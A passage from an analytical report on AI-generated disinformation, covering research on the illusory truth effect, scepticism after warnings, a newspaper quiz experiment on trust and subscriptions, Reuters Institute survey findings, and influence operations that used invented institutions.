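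OpenAI also has an interest in low ratings, since they suggest that its products do little harm. CyberScoop notes that the company was not neutral in the data-centre case, because it was raising money to build data centres. But evidence of a powerful foreign campaign would have helped it discredit local opposition, and it still reported finding no sign of a wider impact. That makes the low ratings easier to believe.

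Exposing a campaign can bring it attention that its operators never got. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, E&E News expected the findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data-centre debate, which had become heated before the November 2026 midterm elections.

Reach is also a poor measure of effect. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, and it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Researchers still debate what it achieved. Low reach is more informative, because posts that nobody saw can't have persuaded anyone. Harassment is an exception, because it can do harm even if only the target reads it.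 The Data Center Bandwagon operators, for example, tried to generate insults against the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

The last objection is that much of this evidence is old. DC Weekly's operators used a model now several generations old, and the 2024 elections came before anyone could easily make a convincing video. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability".

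The third view's claim that attention is limited should last, because better models won't give people more hours in the day. Its claim that distribution stays expensive is more vulnerable, because AI agents can increasingly run accounts and cultivate followers. Russian operators seem to recognize this. RUSI's *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?* reports that the main idea among Russian actors is to use AI to automate and scale whole influence operations.

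## Whether audiences become discerning or merely distrustful

If software can both run accounts and write their posts, a campaign could show people the same claim many times. Audiences might get better at rejecting false claims, or they might start to distrust true reports too. Psychologists have tested both possibilities in experiments on repeated claims and on how people rate true and false news.

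### What repetition does to belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements they probably can't judge, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days", and later rate a mixture of old and new ones. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

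*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. For news headlines, the effect was only 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.34). The effect was also larger if people just read a statement when they first saw it (0.47) than if they had to judge whether it was true (0.10). Someone scrolling through a feed is probably closer to just reading.

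Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In their second experiment, 57 people saw trivia statements and rated them a week later on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen before | Average truth rating |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
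| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first showing added 0.62 points, the next eight added 0.52 together, and the next eighteen added 0.09, which could be chance. On these numbers, a campaign that shows a claim 27 times to one person gains 1.23 points of belief, while one that shows it once to each of 27 people gains about 17 across them. A campaign that can't reach new people therefore gains little from flooding the same audience with extra content.

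Hassan and Barber used only true trivia statements, such as facts about giraffes, and participants had no reason to suspect a motive behind them. They describe an earlier experiment by Koch and Zerback in which a newspaper interview repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their trust in the speaker and, in turn, their belief in the claim. Political propaganda is probably more like the interview than the trivia.

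A language model can reword a claim each time and post it from a different account. In three experiments with 718 Americans, Pillai and Fazio tested whether this makes repetition more effective (*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*). In the last experiment, participants saw some true headlines three times in the same words from the same person, and others in three different wordings from three different people. They later rated the first group 3.81 and the second 3.82 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.64 for new headlines, so varying the wording and the speaker made almost no difference.

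Participants hardly kept track of who had shared what. In the second experiment, they guessed that an average of 1.92 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and 2.11 for those that came from three. This is mildly reassuring about AI swarms, which are supposed to work by making strangers seem to agree. But Pillai and Fazio also cite studies in which people responded to agreement they could see at a glance, such as a thread of comments under a post. A fake crowd probably achieves more in one comment section than scattered across a feed. Rewording still helps a campaign avoid detection, and it doesn't weaken the effect of repetition.

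### Repetition where most items are false

Believing familiar statements is a sensible habit if most of what people hear is true. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that the habit is an adaptation to sources that usually tell the truth but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a source is twice as likely to state any particular true claim as any particular false one, and a reader starts out 50% sure of a claim. Hearing it once should make the reader about 67% sure, and hearing it twice 80% sure. If the source is instead half as likely to state a true claim as a false one, repetition should lower the reader's belief, to about 33% after one hearing and 20% after two.

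To test this, Orchinik and colleagues randomly assigned people to a mostly true set of news headlines (12 true, 4 false) or a mostly false set (4 true, 12 false). In three rounds, participants said whether they would like, comment on or share the headlines. They then rated how much they believed 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Three true and three false headlines were repeats from the first part.

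*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports that among 4,947 participants, repetition had a substantially smaller effect on belief in an environment where most headlines were false. Most participants there did not believe repeated headlines more than new ones, and some believed them less. The effects were small in either environment. In an earlier version of the analysis, repetition raised belief by an average of 2.0 points out of 100, and the environment made a difference of 1.5 points. In a second experiment, which used statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, participants' trust in the speaker best predicted how much repetition raised their belief.

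This is some of the best evidence that saturation could weaken campaigns. People seem to have adjusted within a single sitting, and they could do so without working out which repeated headlines were false. However, three-quarters of the headlines in the low-quality set were false. Science Feedback judged about a quarter of its TikTok sample misleading, the same share that was false in Orchinik and colleagues' high-quality set, where repetition still increased belief. A feed would need a much larger share of misleading content before its users had the same reason to adjust.

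Other studies found no adjustment. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about invented brands, some labelled as advertising and others as results of scientific studies. Advertising made up 20% of the statements for one group and 60% for the other. Both groups believed repeated statements more than new ones, by a similar amount. When participants in a second experiment had to judge each statement's truth when they first saw it, repetition had no effect in either group. Ye and colleagues also found no relation across studies between the share of true statements and the size of the repetition effect, though their estimate is imprecise.

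The most likely explanation for the conflict is that people adjust only if they notice that much of what they see is false. News headlines often give some clue, but hardly anyone can tell whether an obscure trivia statement is true, and advertising isn't necessarily false. If this explanation is right, audiences could adjust to a flood of crude fakes but not to a flood of plausible ones, unless someone warned them. Ye and colleagues found that repetition backfired when participants learned that a source was unreliable, with its repeated statements rated 0.73 standard deviations below new ones, though that estimate comes from only 16 results. A covert campaign avoids this effect by hiding the source.

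### How the measure decides the verdict

If people believe fewer false claims, they may have become better judges, or they may just believe less of everything. Suppose they believe 80% of true reports and 50% of false ones before a flood, and 50% and 20% after it. The gap is 30 points both times, so they have not become better at telling true reports from false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) uses the same figures to show that people with equal discernment can make very different errors.

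| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in true items | 80% | 50% |
| Belief in false items | 50% | 20% |
| Discernment (the gap between them) | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct judgements if 90% of items are true | 77% | 53% |
| Correct judgements if half are true | 65% | 65% |
| Correct judgements if 10% are true | 53% | 77% |

Discernment didn't change, because belief in true items fell as much as belief in false ones. A researcher who asked only about false items would report a success, while one who asked only about true items would report serious harm. A campaign spreading a false story has lost more than half of its believers, but a politician who wants the public to dismiss a real recording now has a much easier task. Readers judge more items correctly after the flood only if most of what they see is false.

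Discernment itself has more than one measure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, uses

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true items that people accept, *F* is the share of false items that they accept, and *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. In the example, *d*′ is 0.84 both before and after. But suppose belief in true items falls from 80% to 70%, and belief in false items from 10% to 5%. The simple gap then shrinks from 70 points to 65, while *d*′ rises slightly, from 2.12 to 2.17. Two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same answers.

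### How well people judge the news

Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Where the researchers had individual data, about 80% of participants rated true news above false news, and 59% erred towards doubt. People were just as good at telling true from false when the news favoured the other political side, but they doubted it more, whether it was true or false.

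If people already doubt true news too much, making them warier will probably do more harm than good, as long as most of the news they see is true. But whether researchers find this excess doubt depends on which false stories they use. Most of these studies took theirs from fact-checking sites, which tend to pick claims that are striking and clearly false. Three papers instead had people rate headlines soon after publication, before fact-checkers had sorted them. The 10,170 participants in those studies, all American, were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. A feed is more like a stream of fresh headlines than a fact-checker's archive. Pfänder and Altay's literature searches also ended in March 2024, and people wrote almost all the false news in the studies.

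Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, came closer to testing saturation by varying the share of false news people saw. In two experiments, 2,735 Americans rated headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news. Exposure also increased overconfidence, and people who overrate their own judgement have less reason to check what they doubt. These results may not apply to a feed full of machine-made content, which could be mostly true or harmless.

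### What warnings do

Many people hear about AI fakes from news reports, fact-checks and media literacy lessons before they knowingly see one. These warnings alone can make people more sceptical. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw either one of these, presented as a realistic social media post, or nothing, and then rated several true and false claims.

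In the United States and Poland, most of the interventions reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. In Hong Kong the effects were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and colleagues also tested versions intended as improvements, such as a fact-check that focused on the claim instead of blaming whoever made it, but these did no better. Most of the interventions had no effect on trust in institutions. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up survey, all the effects had disappeared a week later.

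*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2023 experiment on warnings about AI, with 897 Canadians. Some watched a two-minute video showing how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Others watched a video about making art with the same tools, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, each a headline with a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine and four were fabricated with AI.

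People who saw the disinformation video called more items fake, with an odds ratio of 1.16, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 54%. They doubted genuine items as well as fabricated ones and were no better at telling them apart. Many wrote afterwards that they no longer knew what to believe. But the increase in "fake" answers is a fragile result, because a separate measure of the tendency to answer "fake" did not differ reliably between the groups, and the disinformation video's effect was statistically indistinguishable from the art video's.

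The more worrying result is that everyone did badly. Average *d*′ was 0.15, equivalent to being right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Tulin and colleagues had picked items that were neither too easy nor too hard, so this isn't a fair estimate for news in general, but it does show that people can do little better than guess when a false story is plausible and comes with a good picture.

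Warnings don't always make people doubt all sources equally. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found in two experiments that coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news, a pattern that would help established outlets. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media, which may explain the difference.

### Whether people can tell what is machine-made

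Doubt would do less damage if people could direct it at synthetic content, but they mostly can't tell which content is synthetic. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, asked people to distinguish AI-generated health advice from advice written by humans, and found little sign that anyone could. Neither living with the condition nor training in recognising AI text helped. Participants relied on features of the writing that were poor guides to who had written it.

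Earlier tests gave similar results. Shulman and colleagues cite an online game in which about 2,000 players correctly identified the origin of 54% of texts and 45% of images. In another study they cite, people correctly judged the origin of answers to health questions about 65% of the time. They also cite evidence that training helps people recognise AI-generated video. Image and video generators have improved a lot since those studies, so people relying on their eyes probably do worse now.

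People who can't recognise AI content may still be good judges of truth, since a human can write a false story and a roofing contractor's machine-written page can be accurate. Participants in Pfänder and Altay's studies could judge a story by its content, and false news tends to be more sensational and more politically slanted than true news. Those clues remain as software improves, because campaigns often need sensational claims to get attention. Better software does remove clumsy wording and distorted hands, so people who relied on such flaws may not notice that their method has stopped working. Some will also see flaws in genuine material, as the people who took Saeed Ismail for an AI creation did.

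People may become most suspicious when human and machine-made content are mixed. Shulman and colleagues describe an earlier study of profiles on an online marketplace, in which people distrusted profiles they thought AI had written, but only when these appeared alongside human-written ones. That fits signalling theory, because using AI can only mark someone out as lazy or deceitful if other people don't use it. Most of the web and most feeds are mixed at present, but this suspicion could fade as AI use becomes normal. However, this is only one study, and it looked at marketplace profiles rather than attempts to influence an election.

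### What short experiments can't show

Almost all of these results come from paid participants who answered questions online, usually in a single session. Researchers asked them to judge accuracy, which makes people think about it more than they normally would. Pfänder and Altay expect people on social media to be less discerning than in experiments, and perhaps less sceptical too. But people outside experiments can avoid sources they consider unreliable, so they may be better protected than their ratings of individual headlines suggest.

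A single session also can't show the effect of repeated exposure. Suppose a warning lowers belief in true news by 2 points and the effect halves every day. After a week, only 0.02 points would be left, and a follow-up survey like that of Hoes and colleagues would find no effect. But someone warned every day would settle at 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points below their original level for as long as the warnings continued. People might instead get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

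Tulin and colleagues suggest that years of warnings may already have inclined people to call news fake, because even participants who watched no video leaned slightly that way. But the leaning in that group was too small to distinguish from zero.

Survey experiments that pay people to rate headlines also can't detect whether people are avoiding the news, because they show participants stories they might otherwise have avoided. Someone tired of working out what is real may stop following the news altogether, which would suit a campaign that wants voters to disengage.

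Researchers can follow people for longer if they don't try to control what those people see. *Misinformation in action* combined repeated surveys of Americans with records of their online behaviour. People exposed to fake news trusted mainstream media less, whichever party they supported. But exposed moderates and conservatives had more confidence in political institutions, at a time when their side was in power. So the distrust was selective, at least in that period. The study can't show how much of the distrust was caused by fake news, because people who already distrust mainstream media may be more likely to visit fake news sites.

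## Whether doubt sends people to established sources

A newspaper can track its own website to see whether doubtful readers leave or read more. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that used such tracking at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily with about 285,000 online subscribers. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes Filipe Campante on the idea behind the experiment, that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

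### How an outlet can gain while losing trust

In the researchers' model, readers want accurate reports, so demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises, where variance measures how far its reports tend to stray from the truth. Generative AI adds Δ to the variance of every ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet can filter out some of the fakes, so AI adds only αΔ to its variance, where α is between 0 and 1. Its reports become less reliable, but they worsen less than other outlets' reports do, so demand for a sufficiently trustworthy outlet can rise.

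Suppose an outlet is worth 5 minus its variance to a reader. A newspaper with a variance of 1 is worth 4, and a free website with a variance of 2 is worth 3. The newspaper costs 1.5, so it is worth only 2.5 after the subscription, and the reader prefers the website. AI-generated content then raises the website's variance by Δ = 2, to 4. The newspaper filters out most of this content (α = 0.25), so its variance rises by only 0.5, to 1.5. The website is now worth 1 and the newspaper is worth 2 after the subscription, so the reader subscribes even though the newspaper is less reliable than before. If the newspaper couldn't filter at all (α = 1), it would be worth only 0.5 after the subscription, and the reader would stay with the website.

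But people can also spend their time on something other than news. If watching a series is worth 2.25 to this reader, they would have used the website before AI but would now give up news altogether. The same flood can therefore lead some people to subscribe and others to avoid news, depending on how much they wanted news in the first place.

### The experiment

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, Campante and colleagues invited readers to take a quiz through a pop-up on the website and an email to subscribers. The 17,199 participants got one of two quizzes at random. One group saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had made the left picture, the right, both or neither. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they came from.

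Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, and only about 2% got all three right. In the geography quiz, which used similar pictures, they got 88% right. The AI group therefore learned how bad they were at spotting fakes, while the control group did an easy quiz.

Afterwards, the AI group was more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. That is only about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, but average concern was already around 5.6, so it had little room to rise. The AI group also trusted every source less, including the newspaper that had sent them the quiz.

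| Source | Average trust in the control group (0 to 3) | Effect of the AI quiz, in points | Effect relative to the control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

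The effects are small, averaging about 0.05 standard deviations. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) put the fall at 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper. The last column fits the model well, because readers lost a much larger share of their trust in the platforms than in the newspaper. The middle column fits less well, because trust in TikTok and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by almost the same number of points. However, readers had hardly any trust in TikTok to begin with.

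### What readers did afterwards

The researchers could link about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. These participants averaged about 4.7 visits a day to the newspaper's pages. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group made 2.5% more visits than expected based on the control group. The effect then faded, from 1.8% over the first five days to 1.4% over the next five and 0.7% by days 16 to 20. After day five, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

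The additional visits came from people going directly to the newspaper, not from links on social media. They seem to have been mainly to politics and economics coverage, and visits to sport didn't increase. Readers didn't click on more articles about AI either, so curiosity about the subject of the quiz probably doesn't explain the rise.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of people still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 2.1), which means about a third fewer cancellations. In a sample of 6,158 people, that is roughly 35 subscribers. Campante and colleagues estimate that this increase in retention would bring the newspaper €456,000 a year.

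Yet the quiz didn't change how much people said they were willing to pay. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about 1.3%. This result doesn't support the prediction, from an extension of the model, that trustworthy outlets can charge more as misinformation spreads. But subscribers may have answered with the price they already knew. Together, the evidence suggests that doubt made some readers less likely to leave at the current price, a smaller effect than making the newspaper worth more to everyone.

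People read more of a newspaper they had just said they trusted slightly less. Surveys that show falling trust in news may therefore exaggerate how much people are turning away from it, at least among those who already have an outlet they like.

### Loyal readers and one short quiz

About 94% of the participants were already subscribers, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at an average of 2.91 out of 3. The experiment can show whether doubt keeps such people loyal, but it provides very little evidence about whether doubt would attract someone who gets their news from TikTok.

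Light readers are the closest the experiment comes to such people. The quiz raised their concern about misinformation as much as it raised heavy readers' concern (0.31 standard deviations in both groups). Heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, made about 0.26 more, while light readers showed no detectable increase. Light readers may still have reacted in the same proportion. They averaged just 0.35 visits a day, so a 2.5% increase would have been less than 0.01 visits, far too small for this experiment to detect. The difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that worried people return to a newspaper only if they already have the habit.

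The trial's registration shows that the researchers had planned the comparison of heavy and light readers in advance (Campante (2025), in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*). They also found a clearer effect among people who read little about politics, whose visits rose by 3.4%, than among those who read a lot about it. The registration doesn't mention this second comparison, so it deserves less weight. If it holds up, it would mean that doubt can increase reading among people who aren't devoted to political news, which would be good for newspapers.

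The quiz also differs greatly from a feed full of AI fakes. It took about four minutes, came from the newspaper, and reminded readers that the newspaper knew about AI fakes. Some may have stayed because they appreciated the quiz or saw the newspaper as a guide to the problem. Someone who has seen hundreds of fakes on Instagram gets no such reminder. Repeated exposure could strengthen the effect, or people could get tired of checking and leave.

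In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the AI quiz on concern or trust. Average trust in the newspaper was 2.997 out of 3 in this sample, so it had almost no room to vary. The result for concern is more informative, because the survey would have detected an effect as large as the original one. Unless the new sample differed in some important way, lasting worry probably doesn't explain why fewer people cancelled. The quiz may have persuaded some readers not to cancel in the following weeks, and they may then have kept paying out of habit.

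A much larger trial could settle some of this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025), a registration, describes a plan to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three equal groups in September 2025: one given access to an article with a quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, one emailed a link to an unrelated story, and one sent no email. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the article from the effect of getting an email from the newspaper, and the third group shows how subscribers behave without any email.

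The researchers have marked the trial as completed but haven't published results. If about 4% of subscribers cancel within five months, groups of 50,000 would let the trial detect a difference as small as about 0.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 in the first trial. But many people ignore such emails. If only a fifth of the group read the article and it raised those readers' retention by 1.1 points, the difference across the whole group would be 0.22 points, which even this trial might miss. This trial also teaches people to spot fakes, whereas the quiz in the first mainly showed them that they couldn't, so a different result wouldn't necessarily contradict the first.

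### Where people say they would check a claim

Population surveys include people the newspaper experiment missed. Every year the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, surveys roughly 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories about their news habits. In 2025 it asked where they would go to check something important that they suspected was false. Press Gazette reports that 38% named a news source they trusted, 14% social media and 9% AI chatbots.

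The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* found that people most often said they would turn to a trusted news source, ahead of official sources and search engines. The share rises to 43%, still less than half of the public, if it includes people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media. 13% didn't know what they would do. People probably overstate how often they check anything, since checking sounds responsible and takes effort.

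People who would turn to news outlets to check a story mostly trust them already. About half of respondents would do this in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, where trust in news is high, and fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where it is lower. People with little formal education were much less likely than graduates to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. The 20% of respondents who couldn't place themselves on the political left or right were also much less likely to name these sources, and 29% of them had no idea where they would check. A campaign seeking people who have no reliable way to check its stories would find many of them in these groups.

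Younger adults named news media about as often as older people did, but were much more likely to also consult other users' comments, social media and chatbots. Comments are a risky place to check a rumour because the people running the campaign that spread it can write them too.

In Britain, Denmark and Germany, people often named public broadcasters such as the BBC, DR and ARD, along with upmarket newspapers. *Bild* and MailOnline have huge audiences, but neither was among the ten most frequently named brands in its country, which supports the view that a reputation for accuracy has a value separate from popularity. In the United States, where people disagree about which outlets deserve that reputation, the brands named included Fox News, which many people on the right use and many others distrust.

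### What people do the rest of the time

Doubt does not appear to be driving people to established outlets on a large scale, since those outlets' audiences should then have grown as fakes multiplied. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) describes a continued move to the platforms where people expect to find fakes, even as concern about what is real and what is fake online rose by 4 points in a year, to 62%. For the first time, more people got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%).

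Use of those websites and apps has fallen by 12 points since 2020, a loss of about a fifth of their audience. A 2.5% increase in visits that lasts a few days is tiny by comparison. Doubt might have slowed the decline, but it is clearly weaker than whatever is drawing people to the platforms. The Reuters Institute thinks that is convenience, since most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok come across news while they are there for something else.

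The share of people who trust most news most of the time fell from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the question was first asked in 2015. Trust in the most widely used individual brands held up better. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, it fell much further than any single brand's rating.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose people trust 50% of the news they get from news brands and 22% of what they see on social media. If social media's share of their news rises from 30% to 40%, the share of all their news that they trust falls from about 42% to 39%, even though they trust each source as much as before. A fall in overall trust can therefore reflect a change in where people get their news, and needn't mean that they trust good newspapers less.

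In these figures, people who worry about fakes don't seem to blame the brands they know, which favours established outlets. But trust in a brand does little to protect someone who rarely reads it. The Reuters Institute (2025) had already noted that every generation values trusted brands with a record of accuracy, even if people don't use them as often as they once did.

So far, there is little sign that fakes are making people give up on news. In 2026, 42% of people said they sometimes or often avoided it, about the same as the year before, even though concern about fakes had jumped. The figure has risen from 29% in 2017, but much of that increase may have other causes. Norway and Denmark had some of the largest rises in 2026, which the Reuters Institute links to heavy coverage of the Greenland crisis and, in Norway, of scandals involving the crown princess. People seem to avoid news at least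 as much because it is upsetting or repetitive as because they doubt it.

Falling interest in news is a worse sign for established outlets. The share of people who are very or extremely interested has dropped by 13 points since 2021, to just under 46%. In the model, readers who care less about news are quicker to give it up for something else, so the same amount of doubt should produce more avoiders and fewer subscribers. The newspaper experiment couldn't show this because nearly all its participants cared enough about news to pay for it.

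### Creators and chatbots

News audiences are also moving to individuals. In 2026, 27% of people got news from creators who focus on it, such as HugoDécrypte in France, and 46% got some from creators of any kind. This partly fits the idea that people will look for a known face when they can't trust content, but they seem to choose creators mostly because they find them entertaining and easy to understand. The public as a whole rated creators above traditional outlets on both of those qualities, but below them on trustworthiness and impartiality.

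Most people who get news from creators haven't left established news. On average they use more traditional media than others do, and only 3% of all respondents said that news creators met all their needs. But they rated creators above traditional outlets on every quality in the survey, including trustworthiness, so growing doubt about anonymous posts could well strengthen creators' influence over them.

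Chatbots are a less common source of news, used by 10% of people each week, up from 7%. Only 20% trust their answers, compared with 22% who trust news on social media. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the original source. They were more likely than people coming from search or social media to click through to verify the story, so chatbots send at least some doubtful readers back to publishers. However, MIT News cites research in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news.

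### Incumbents and newcomers

In the model, saturation gives trusted outlets market power. They can charge more and sell more, while less trusted outlets have to cut their prices. When outlets can choose how much to spend on filtering, higher-quality outlets spend more, which widens their lead. Readers get better filtering but have fewer good alternatives if a trusted outlet raises its price or starts to neglect a subject.

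A new outlet can suffer even if it checks its material as carefully as an established one. If the earlier example also includes a newcomer with the same variance and filtering as the newspaper, both are worth 4 to the reader before AI, when there is too little to filter for filtering to matter. Once AI arrives, the reader knows that the newspaper filters out fakes but has no reason to assume that the newcomer does, so the newspaper is worth 3.5 and the newcomer seems to be worth only 2. The newspaper costs 1.5, so the newcomer would have to be free to compete.

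Something similar happened on Freelancer.com, where employers gave more weight to past ratings once AI had made proposals less informative. Freelancers with no completed jobs could no longer make up for their lack of ratings by writing a careful proposal. News start-ups can earn trust in other ways, such as naming their reporters or covering a town where readers can check the stories, but these take time.

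Payments from AI companies may also favour established publishers. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, counts about 35 publishers with OpenAI agreements and about 20 outlets in Perplexity's programme. Microsoft launched its marketplace with eight publishers. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million over five years. A local start-up would probably struggle to get such a deal, although it faces the same surge in fake content.

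The market for paid news is more open than this suggests. In the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment, 17% of people pay for online news, and 56% of those pay a traditional news organisation. That share is 80% in Britain but only 39% in France, where 34% of payers support outlets that started online, such as Mediapart. In the United States, 21% of payers support individuals. The Mill Media, a young British company, has about 13,000 paying subscribers for local news in six cities. So newcomers can build a reputation, but total demand isn't growing, and new subscribers are harder to find as fewer people visit news sites.

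The advantage of established outlets also depends on whether readers notice careful work. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from. An outlet that replaces photographers with software may therefore lose few readers, at least until it is caught publishing something false. If so, a well-known outlet could keep its reputation for years while spending less on the checking that earned it.

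### People who trust no established outlet

People who think newspapers lie have no reason to turn to them because of a flood of fakes. Only 25% of Americans, and 15% of those on the political right, trust most news most of the time. The model can apply to these people, because demand depends on which source they believe will filter out the fakes. If they believe a partisan commentator will do this, growing doubt about everything else will push them towards that commentator, whether or not the commentator is accurate.

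This limits how much a return to trusted sources can weaken campaigns. Subscribers to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* already had a good place to check rumours, and doubt kept a few more of them reading it. People who distrust the press probably need one more, but they are the least likely to go to a newspaper. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone became less likely to believe false stories, so even for subscribers the benefit is only inferred from what they read.

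Established sources can also manipulate. In Hungary and Serbia, where the press faces serious restrictions, people used news creators about as much as the global average, while use was lower in most of Europe. The Reuters Institute sees creators there as possible independent voices. If a flood of machine-generated content made audiences in such countries retreat to the largest and most familiar outlets, it could strengthen official propaganda and make it harder for an honest journalist with a new YouTube channel to be believed.

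## Whether campaigns can counterfeit or borrow credibility

If saturation makes people rely more on sources they already trust, campaigns have more reason to borrow credibility by imitating, infiltrating or hiring those sources. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, said in a 2024 report carried by KQED that operators need to get their content in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

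In the earlier worked example, a trusted name helps a fake more when the channel holds more fakes. There, 80 of 100 true items carried a mark, such as a well-known masthead. Suppose a campaign gets one fake published under that masthead. If the channel holds only 10 fakes, a calibrated reader believes the marked fake with probability 80/81, or 0.99, and an unmarked item with probability 20/29, or 0.69. The masthead makes the fake about 1.4 times as believable. If the channel holds 1,000 fakes, belief in an unmarked item falls to 0.02, and the masthead makes the fake about 50 times as believable. But placing more fakes under the masthead makes it less credible. If the campaign placed 80 there, readers would have reason to believe only half of what appeared under it.

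### Invented institutions

The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, presents itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website dates from February 2025 and ranks countries on a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. Almost all the articles OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the Burke site credited it to an Australian professor of food science.

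The site also claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site listed at least three current or former experts from her think tank, the Council on Foreign Relations, and that none of them had heard of it. UNICEF denied the site's claim that it was a partner. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites.

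Copying articles and names takes very little effort, but it got the operators little attention outside their Telegram channels. Both Brandt and OpenAI consider the infrastructure more significant than the reach, because operators could expand it later. But the institute had already been given 18 months to find an audience. The operators also left mistakes a careful reader could catch, such as calling Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

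A second Russian operation invested much more in its front. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, calls it "Dark Clark", after an invented manager named Mia Clark. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026) describes how the operators used that name to hire, pay and direct researchers in Latin America for a "Social Research Center". The center, which said it studied Latin America's Indian diaspora and relations with India, published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Its employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this the most complex front identity it has disrupted.

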